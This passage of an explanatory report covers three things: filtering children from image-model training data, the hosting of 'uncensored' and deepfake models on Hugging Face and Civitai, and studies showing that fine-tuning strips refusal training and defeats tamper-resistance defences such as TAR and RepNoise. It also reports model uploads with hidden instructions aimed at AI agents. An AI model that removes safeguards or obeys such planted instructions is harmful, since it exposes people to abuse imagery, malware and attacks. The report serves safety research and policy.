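Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models, which took well under an hour on one GPU. A user then needed no more attempts than with the unfiltered model for the larger collection, and one more for the smaller. The age gap shrank to about three years. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection". One extra attempt is unlikely to deter anyone, but the conclusion slightly overstates their measurements because some of the age gap remained.

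Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted models to draw a particular child. They tested this with three child actors who were not yet famous at the time of the training images. Five people from the researchers' own circle rated the results, because the researchers thought it unethical to show such pictures to outside raters without the children's consent. The panel was small, so the evidence is weaker than for the main experiment. The result still matters because offenders also make images that resemble real children.

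Because the detector was imperfect, these models may have been trained on some images of children, and fine-tuning may only have revived what they had learned. To test this, the researchers chose a subject the model could not have been trained on. Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character, first appeared in November 2022, after Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unmodified model never drew it when prompted by name or by description. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled and got 85.

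A cartoon cat is an easy concept to restore because it always looks much the same and the model could already generate cats and cartoons. Children vary far more, but a model trained without images of them could still generate adults, and an attacker would only have to train it to produce the kind of picture they want. The result therefore probably applies to children too, though a test of one cartoon character, judged by one of the researchers, can't settle the matter. The result also fits the view of Casper and colleagues that exclusion works better for whole scientific fields, which take far more training to restore than a single visual concept seems to.

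### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked their models for pictures of playgrounds, mothers and women. With the larger collection, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds. The researchers suspect this is because every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The smaller collection includes many pictures without people, and filtering it did not measurably worsen the model's drawings of playgrounds.

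Filtered models could still generate images of mothers, but raters judged the women to be older. With the larger collection, images of women and mothers also looked like paintings or other artwork more often. A standard measure of overall image quality detected almost none of these changes because it averages over many subjects, so a developer who checked only that measure could easily conclude that the filter had no side effects.

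A more selective filter corrected the mothers' ages and the excess of painted women in the larger collection, but with the smaller collection it led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on billions of pictures to draw playgrounds well enough, because plenty of examples would remain. They still expect some distortion, since a filter removes some kinds of mother or playground more often than others. Thorn had warned in its guide that overly clean training data could weaken a model in unrelated areas.

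### From glasses to abuse images

How far these results apply to the real harm depends first on the stand-in. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, reports a purer test of whether models combine concepts. The researchers trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people with glasses, but none showing both. Given enough training data, the models could draw blond people with glasses. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, some of the children that the detector missed may have been wearing glasses, so those models may not have had to combine the two concepts.

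Both teams used glasses, however, which are a small addition to a face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse images are more complex, and that their test covered only pictures with faces, where any visible bodies were clothed. They cannot confirm that a model would combine the concepts in abuse images as well as it combined those in their test. If that combination is harder, filtering protects an unmodified model better than their figures suggest.

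This doubt matters less for open-weight models, because offenders do not need the model to combine the two concepts itself. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train off-the-shelf models on existing abuse images. This teaches the model both concepts, whichever one the developer left out. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models.

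The experiment's two collections contained a few million and a few tens of millions of pictures, while commercial developers use billions. Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would be less effective on a larger collection, since a detector with the same error rate would miss more pictures of children and the model would generalise better. They point out that their larger collection required fewer attempts. This is suggestive at best, because that collection also had a higher share of children, and the detector missed more of them. But the general argument is sound as long as detectors don't improve. A wealthy developer might pay for better detection, and the researchers accept that an imperfect filter could still remove enough pictures to make misuse of an unmodified model impossible.

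The researchers used the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x because it was popular with offenders. They expect similar results from later designs, because filtering changes the training data and not the design, but they did not test any. They also did not test removing sexual content, which is the approach Stability AI, Runway and Black Forest Labs chose. The Sprigatito result gives some reason to think that fine-tuning would undo that removal too.

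A direct test would answer many of these questions, but few people are legally allowed to run one. In the United States it is illegal to generate abuse images even to check a model's safety. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines may store abuse images but may not test whether models can make them, while the police may run such tests but can lack the money or expertise. Britain has begun to loosen this restriction with the 2026 Act, which lets ministers permit chosen organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, quotes the head of the Internet Watch Foundation calling the plan a potentially "vital step". WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, announces a way to avoid the problem by testing a model for harmful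 abilities without producing any output.

### Filtering as one layer among several

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a closed provider would combine it with other safeguards, which can make a few extra attempts matter. A user needs roughly two attempts to succeed without the filter and twelve with it. If a provider detected one abusive attempt in ten and then closed the account, it would catch 19% of users who make two attempts and 72% of those who make twelve. The researchers note that this benefit shrinks if people can open new accounts, and they leave the combined effect for future work. Thorn's guide recommends the separation only for open models, where this kind of monitoring is impossible.

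Thorn also expects filtering to make a model less likely to produce an abuse image in response to an innocent prompt, which would benefit users who never modify the model. The experiments did not measure this effect, and their results don't contradict it.

Child-safety organisations still support the advice. In *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of the pledges, Thorn writes that removing abuse images from training data "isn't enough" and that more companies need a strategy against the combination of concepts. It wants companies to apply the same safeguards to open-weight models as to closed ones, and to look for additional safeguards that withstand modification. The review relies partly on companies' own reports, which Thorn did not verify.

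The paper by Kale and colleagues is the closest thing to a reply, since one of its two lead authors works at Thorn. They cite the experiments by Creţu and colleagues without disputing them. They list the effect of partial data cleaning as an open problem but consider resistance to harmful fine-tuning more urgent. Ideally, users could teach a model either concept separately, but the model would resist learning both together. Kale and colleagues say that researchers have hardly explored this, and that methods for building such resistance often require training on material the law forbids researchers to use.

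In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the loss of quality by training an image model on unfiltered data but encouraging it to store safe and unsafe knowledge in separate branches. The developer can then switch the unsafe branch off. Their models produced better images than models trained only on safe data. In an open release, the developer would have to leave the unsafe branch out of the published file, or users could switch it back on. Even then, someone could try to teach the model the missing concept, as Creţu and colleagues did with Sprigatito.

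Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes pictures of children harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user". She wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic attackers and publish the results. She says many companies publicly support the child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well those measures work.

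## Hosting sites and the spread of modified models

Someone who wants a model without safeguards can often download one that another person has already modified. Downloading it requires none of the skill needed to remove the safeguards. How far a modified model spreads depends largely on the sites where people share it.

The two best-documented sites are Hugging Face and Civitai. Hugging Face is the main place for publishing open-weight models of every kind. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, writes that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. Civitai specialises in image models. Its users share complete models and small add-on files, which are loaded alongside a model to make it draw a particular style, object or face.

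These add-ons take little effort to make and even less to download. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found uploaders who had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a video tutorial that promised a result in 15 minutes on a home computer.

### Counts of modified models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which uploaders use for models whose safeguards they have removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported this figure in November in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication Transformer. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, reported that the site hosted over 2.9 million models in total that July, so roughly one in 450 had such a tag.

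Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses untagged modified models and includes tagged ones whose safeguards partly survived. In one uploader's own tests, a tagged model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. The count may also include the same modification several times, since people often repost compressed versions of a popular model. It therefore gives a rough idea of how easy such models are to find.

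Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a much more thorough count of models that imitate real people. They collected the records of all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The researchers checked the tag and found that it was almost always used for models that make deepfakes, photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person.

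Only 2,804 people had uploaded these models, which averaged more than 5,300 downloads per uploader. One person had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the uploaders had shared just one. Of the hundred most-downloaded models, 97 imitated a woman. The tag also only loosely described the people depicted, at least one of whom had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 popular versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on both sites by hand, using each model's name and description. They found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. More than a third of the FLUX add-ons on Civitai imitated a real person. On Hugging Face, models advertised for sexual content, mostly without a named person, accounted for about a tenth of the sampled models' monthly downloads, or some 700,000.

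More recent evidence about Hugging Face comes from reporters who searched for particular files. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who had posted more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Other users had posted similar files for actresses and singers, many of whom became famous as teenagers. This kind of investigation proves that the files were there and that anyone could find them, but not how common they are.

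### From counts to harm

These numbers don't measure how many victims there are, because one downloaded file can produce thousands of pictures or none, and a single collector may account for dozens of downloads. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see how people used the models after downloading them. They also left out models shared only in private groups.

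Uploaders' descriptions don't reliably show how many of the models were meant for sexual images either. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such words out.

Bouchaud and Semenzin, who work for the non-profit AI Forensics, observed more directly what people do. Besides files to download, Hugging Face offers "Spaces", free demonstrations that run a model on the company's servers and need only a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture.

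In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests. An AI model sorted these, and they checked some of its decisions by hand. The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded photograph, nearly always a woman. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, the target was a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, so the celebrity models that dominate the Oxford study may be a poor guide to who the usual victims are.

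Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound, because Spaces that openly offer to undress people would attract more such requests. The figure could also be too high, because a visitor who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch that. The researchers also couldn't tell how many uploaded photographs showed real people. Even so, unlike a download count, the experiment recorded attempts at abuse.

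Public uploads are a particularly poor guide to the spread of models that make child abuse images. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai for making photorealistic pictures of minors, but offenders who train their own models or trade files privately don't need to use a public site. Counting the abuse images doesn't show which models are spreading either, because it is rarely possible to tell from a picture which model produced it.

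### Civitai and the payment companies

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people. Its rules prohibited showing them "in any mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this applied only to pictures on the site. An uploader who advertised a model with harmless pictures did not strictly break the rule, even if the model could generate mature or suggestive ones once downloaded. The site was stricter about child abuse images. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to produce them, and removing another five to ten models a month.

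Businesses that Civitai depended on had already pressured it. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML, whose servers generated images for the site, ended the relationship in December 2023 after 404 Media reported on sexual images users were making there. Payment companies later forced much larger changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes a first round of new bans in spring 2025, when Civitai also stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

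Civitai lost card payments on 23 May despite these concessions, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users had used cards to buy memberships and credits for generating pictures. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. The company called this a requirement "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

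The ban covered far more than sexual deepfakes, and it avoided the difficulty of judging what a model was for. However, Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised an archive. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that they re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though the two figures differ in date and method. Most of the banned models seem not to have reappeared there, so the ban probably made them harder to get.

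Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, also because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Card companies can pressure a site into such restrictions when it depends on small purchases by individuals, but they probably have less power over Hugging Face, which more than 200,000 companies use.

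### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

Hugging Face's rules have always been stricter than Civitai's. They forbid sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any sexual content involving minors, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before posting anything that could help someone make child abuse material, and the company may delete files and suspend accounts. Visitors can report a model, and uploaders can mark one as unsuitable for some audiences, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

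In practice, Hugging Face has mostly acted after outsiders complained, and often slowly. The 5,000 re-uploaded models were still available more than a week after 404 Media reported on them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company later removed some of the tools the two publications had found. When Transformer looked again in June 2026, most of the users from its earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. On 30 July, a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face's chief executive what the company would do about sexual deepfakes of women and children.

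Hugging Face has more control over models run in Spaces than over models that users download. Spaces run on the company's servers, so it could check every request and every picture, and users could not remove the check. The provider of a closed model has much the same control.

Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to examine the code of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. Of the Spaces that output pictures or video, 3% checked the result and none checked the request. Those that did check typically used the filter that Stability AI had attached to the first Stable Diffusion. The audit covered only protections written by a Space's author, so it would have missed any that Hugging Face applied separately. But when the researchers tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces, seven undressed the person in an AI-generated picture at the first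 plain request. According to the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics has since built a prototype that finds such Spaces automatically.

The rules on hacking are harder to apply. Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A language model with its refusals removed may write malicious code if a user asks, but it will also write recipes and tax advice, and the person who modified it may not have intended it for hacking. In early October 2026 the company took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found other models marketed similarly on the site a month later, and the company did not answer questions about the difference.

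In November 2026, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* described five harmful uploads that a security company had found on the site, most of them advertised as uncensored. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but an identical copy of one was still available from another host, which showed 173 downloads. Such uploads can therefore harm people who look for models without safeguards. eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that a partner company scans models on the site for malicious code. These scans do not check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

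In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder" and that Nvidia would help to improve its safety, but he didn't mention models without safeguards. According to an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), the company lists government restrictions on open-source models among the risks to the business. The sale had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still aiming to complete it in the first half of 2027. It is too early to tell whether Hugging Face would remove more models without safeguards under a larger owner.

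### The dispute over models without safeguards

Hardly anyone defends hosting tools for undressing strangers. Language models without refusals are a more difficult case, because they have legitimate users.

Security testers are the clearest example, because they may need working code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous. A request for that code looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or an attacker, so a model trained to refuse attackers will often refuse testers too. Safety researchers also need models that don't refuse, since they can't measure how well a model performs a task it refuses to attempt. Other users object to models that refuse harmless questions because they contain an alarming word. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards calls the safeguards "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model "into an answering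 machine".

The developer also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the developer has an obvious reason to believe it. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is critical of Hugging Face, agrees that unrestricted models are useful for defence.

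Woodward objects to the scale of distribution. A determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, but the site offers the finished product to everyone, and Woodward calls it "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best closed ones, which makes their misuse more serious. Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, but the gap is indeed narrowing. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

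Taking down modified models would mainly affect people with little skill, because professional security teams and capable criminals can modify a model themselves and would only be inconvenienced. The less skilled group includes many curious people and some dangerous ones, and if they can't easily get a modified model elsewhere, taking one down could prevent real harm. This argument gets weaker as safeguards become easier to remove, and WYSU's report suggests that removing them became much easier within months. It would still take some effort and some knowledge of what to look for, which may be enough to deter someone acting on impulse.

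Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". He wants researchers to look for a middle course that would let users adapt a model to their needs without removing every protection. No hosting site currently offers a developed form of this. One uploader of a modified model requires users to accept conditions before downloading it, but a dangerous user can simply agree to them dishonestly.

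### Laws on tools and hosts

Most laws against sexual deepfakes cover the image, so they apply only after someone has made or shared it. Several newer laws target the tools used to make these images.

A European Union ban on "nudification" systems, which make fake nude or sexual pictures of people, began to apply on 2 December 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it prohibits AI systems on the EU market that are designed to create intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material, and it applies to both the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them to make the images.

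Under the provision on reasonable safeguards, an ordinary image editor that undresses people on request could break the law even if nobody built it for that purpose. But it is unclear what safeguards would count as reasonable for a model that anyone can download and change, or whether a site that only stores a file is placing an AI system on the market. A Space that undresses people in the browser seems much easier for regulators to act against than an add-on file that does the same thing on a user's own machine.

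In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence concerning AI tools made for producing child abuse images. A general image generator presumably falls outside the offence until someone adapts it for that purpose. Britain has also legislated against distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes of adults, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that this ban was not yet in force.

The United States has gone less far. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks. Because the removal requirement applies to images, a victim who finds an add-on model trained on her face may have no right under the Act to have it taken down. According to Transformer, the country had not explicitly banned distributing models that can produce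 such images.

These laws all deal with sexual images. They don't apply to a language model that will help with a cyberattack, so the decision to host one currently rests mostly with the site.

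## Refusal training in open language models under systematic testing

The "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face exist because refusal training is easy to undo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples each. The share of test requests that received clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost less than 20 cents. Harmless data weakened refusals less, but fine-tuning Llama-2 on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers still raised its share from 0.3% to 16.1%. In 2024 several teams published training methods meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. That December, Qi, Wei and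 colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested two of these methods and refuted some of the claims made for them.

### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. In the 2023 experiment, models fine-tuned on ten examples also complied with harmful requests unlike any of the ten. Ten examples can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so the models must have had the knowledge already. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes", even though developers use thousands or millions of examples for it.

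They suggest two reasons why harmless data has a similar effect. A model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to decline requests. A company that turns an open model into a homework helper could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing, since the model would still answer homework questions well.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can reduce the damage to a model's refusal training by adding its own safety examples to each customer's data. In one test, mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones reduced the share of requests to which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers from 92% to 23%. Nobody can enforce this safeguard when people fine-tune their own copies of a model.

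### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

For an open-weight model, any resistance has to be built into the parameters before release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods for doing this and found two main strategies. Some methods are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

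Methods of both types often simulate an attack during training. In simplified form, the developer minimises

L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

Here θ are the parameters the developer will publish, and L(θ) is low when the model is safe and useful. The parameters after a short simulated attack are θ′, R(θ′) is a penalty for a bad outcome of that attack, and λ is the penalty's weight. The developer makes R high if the attacked model has become more harmful, to block harmful learning, or if it still works well, to make the model collapse.

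The best-known method that simulates attacks is TAR ("tamper attack resistance"). Tamirisa and colleagues described it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". RepNoise, also from 2024, instead pushes the model's internal signals towards random noise when the model processes harmful material, so that less information remains for fine-tuning to use.

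### The design of TamperBench

Teams that developed such defences used different attacks and measures of harm, so their results were hard to compare. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a common test in *TamperBench*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2026.

They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama family, Alibaba's Qwen family and the French company Mistral AI. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two methods fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which represents accidental damage. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one changed its internal signals while it ran, without changing its parameters.

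An attack's success depends on many small choices about how to carry it out. The researchers therefore ran an automatic search of 40 trials for each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, roughly 7,500 trials in all, and kept the most harmful result of each search. Many earlier evaluations covered only a few variations, which can make a defence look strong because the attack was badly tuned.

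A judge program rated the answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer scored high if it complied with the request and was specific and convincing.

The search kept a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a multiple-choice test of general ability covering 14 subjects. This cap matters because heavy fine-tuning can badly damage a model's abilities while making it more compliant. When the researchers searched for maximum harmfulness without the cap, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced its general score from 59% to 18%, on questions with ten possible answers each. A model this damaged will agree to any request but is unlikely to give useful help. The judge program can miss this because it rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct.

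A single multiple-choice test is a crude measure of ability, but it seems adequate here because tampered models that lost at least 10% on it usually also lost at least 10% on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions.

### What TamperBench found

All 21 models had at least one weakness that raised their harmfulness score above 0.74 within the cap. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmful data was most effective, but fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores.

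Worst-case scores don't show how much of the harm came from tampering. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had little refusal behavior to remove. The smallest models scored lower after tampering than larger ones, but they refused about as often, and the difference came mostly from their worse answers.

The added defences mostly made little difference. In the worst case, Llama 3 scored 0.88 without a defence and 0.87 with one called CRL. CRL did help against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

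TAR did best against deliberate attacks. It lowered the worst case by 0.12, and after these attacks the model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended version. But TAR had also reduced the model's general score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. This loss of about 60% is six times what the benchmark allows an attacker to cause. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. A developer is unlikely to release a model so badly damaged.

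Two of the benchmark's authors, Casper and Simko, had each led development of one of the five defences. They had no obvious reason to want their own methods to fail, which makes the results more credible.

The team then built seven defences from scratch on three models, using the settings each defence's inventors recommended. Four of the seven ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left them harmful after tampering.

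Recommended settings may not suit a new model, so the researchers also tuned two defences, testing them against a much weaker attack with little harmful data. In some cases this helped, as when Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every model still scored 0.82 or higher with either defence. The defences may therefore be more useful to a fine-tuning service, which can screen its customers' data, than to a developer who publishes a model's parameters.

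### Larger models, and a difference between families

The main experiment covered models far smaller than the leading open ones. In a preliminary extension, Hossain and colleagues ran one attack, with 30 search trials, on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. A second attack on Qwen3-32B produced 0.88, almost the same as for the smaller model. These results are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that larger models are more resistant to attack. A tampered large model is also more worrying because it contains more knowledge.

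The researchers found a difference between model families that they could not fully explain. They compared base models with versions that had been through post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows average harmfulness after deliberate tampering, as scored by a second judge program. Its scores were lower than the main judge's but followed the same pattern.

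| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the post-trained Qwen models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions, while the post-trained Llama models were more harmful than theirs. In the Llama family, the two versions mostly refused about equally often, but the post-trained models gave more specific and convincing answers because they kept their ability to follow instructions well. Post-trained Qwen models gave weaker harmful answers than their base versions, and most of them also refused slightly more often. Alibaba has not published the details of its safety training, so outsiders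 can't tell which part of it made the difference. The benefit is small. In the main results, Qwen3-4B's worst-case score was 0.85 with post-training and 0.89 without it.

The second judge also scored TAR more favorably than the first did, with an average of 0.41 compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama 3. TAR's measured protection therefore depends partly on the judge, even though both judges rated the same damaged model.

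### How a defence can look strong to its authors

Casper and colleagues found a gap between developers' claims of thousands of examples and outside results of several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because one training step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps would use 2,400 examples.

For TAR, however, both the developers' figure and the later test results are in steps. Its developers reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a multiple-choice exam that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Under four of five settings, the model's accuracy rose from 29% to over 60% within 66 to 126 steps. Under the fifth, 510 steps had almost no effect, so a developer who tried only that setting would have reported an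 excellent defence.

Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. In the new tests, that earlier method failed within 30 to 40 steps under the same four settings.

The 2024 re-tests by Qi and colleagues show how reported and re-tested results can differ without any dishonesty. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues varied the order and ran each attack five times. Under two of the three original settings, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

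Qi and colleagues did the same with three of the attacks that TAR's developers had used. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and one partially succeeded. Their figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the reported results were real. But for each attack, the best of five runs raised accuracy on the biological-weapons proxy above 60%, close to the level of the original model. An attacker can try again after a failure and keep the best result, so a defence has to be judged by its worst runs rather than a typical one.

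TAR's developers tested 28 attacks, but most were variations on the same approach. They also reported that one common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, though they gave this result little weight in their conclusions.

Developers can also miss what a defence does to the rest of the model. A model trained with a revised version of TAR gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%. On one benchmark, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 22% to 32%. TAR targeted dangerous knowledge, but the training seems to have damaged the model's ordinary refusals as well.

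Outside testers can underestimate a defence by reproducing it badly. This may have happened in Hossain and colleagues' tests with one of the defences that ruined Llama's general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the fault may lie in the data or settings rather than the method. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem for both methods by testing the models that the defences' developers released.

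Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims about defences. Some safes are certified to resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for at least 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which changes to a model a defence is meant to withstand, and for how long. A defence that only prevents accidental damage would still be useful, as long as its developers didn't present it as protection against attackers.

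### Longer attacks and the newest defences

Developers have to choose a defence before release, but attackers can then keep training the model past the point where even a fair test would stop. To measure the effect of this longer training, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack for 3,375 steps, with three settings for each combination.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. For one Llama model under the strongest setting, the defences made practically no difference by the end of training. All six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

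CTRAP, a 2026 method meant to make a model collapse under attack, didn't reliably do so. On the model Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 under the strongest setting, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

The one real exception was VAA, a method from 2025, which kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. The protected model started out less capable, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. VAA was less effective elsewhere. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, and general ability dropped by almost half. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and don't know whether VAA would have protected Zephyr against a longer attack.

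Rosati and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Many defences work, in effect, by slowing fine-tuning down. One way to do this is to make the model's error change so sharply with its parameters that only tiny adjustments are safe. In a standard worst-case analysis, the number of steps grows with

(C × d)² / ε²

where C measures how sharply the error can curve, d is the distance the parameters have to travel, and ε is how precisely the training has to settle. Doubling C therefore quadruples the number of steps. The distance d is hard to increase, because a pretrained model is already close to the parameters that most new tasks need.

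The researchers built a defence on this principle and proved that it slows ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore the normal speed, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. This proof covers a broad class of methods, including their own, but not all. They think future defences will have to do something other than slow training.

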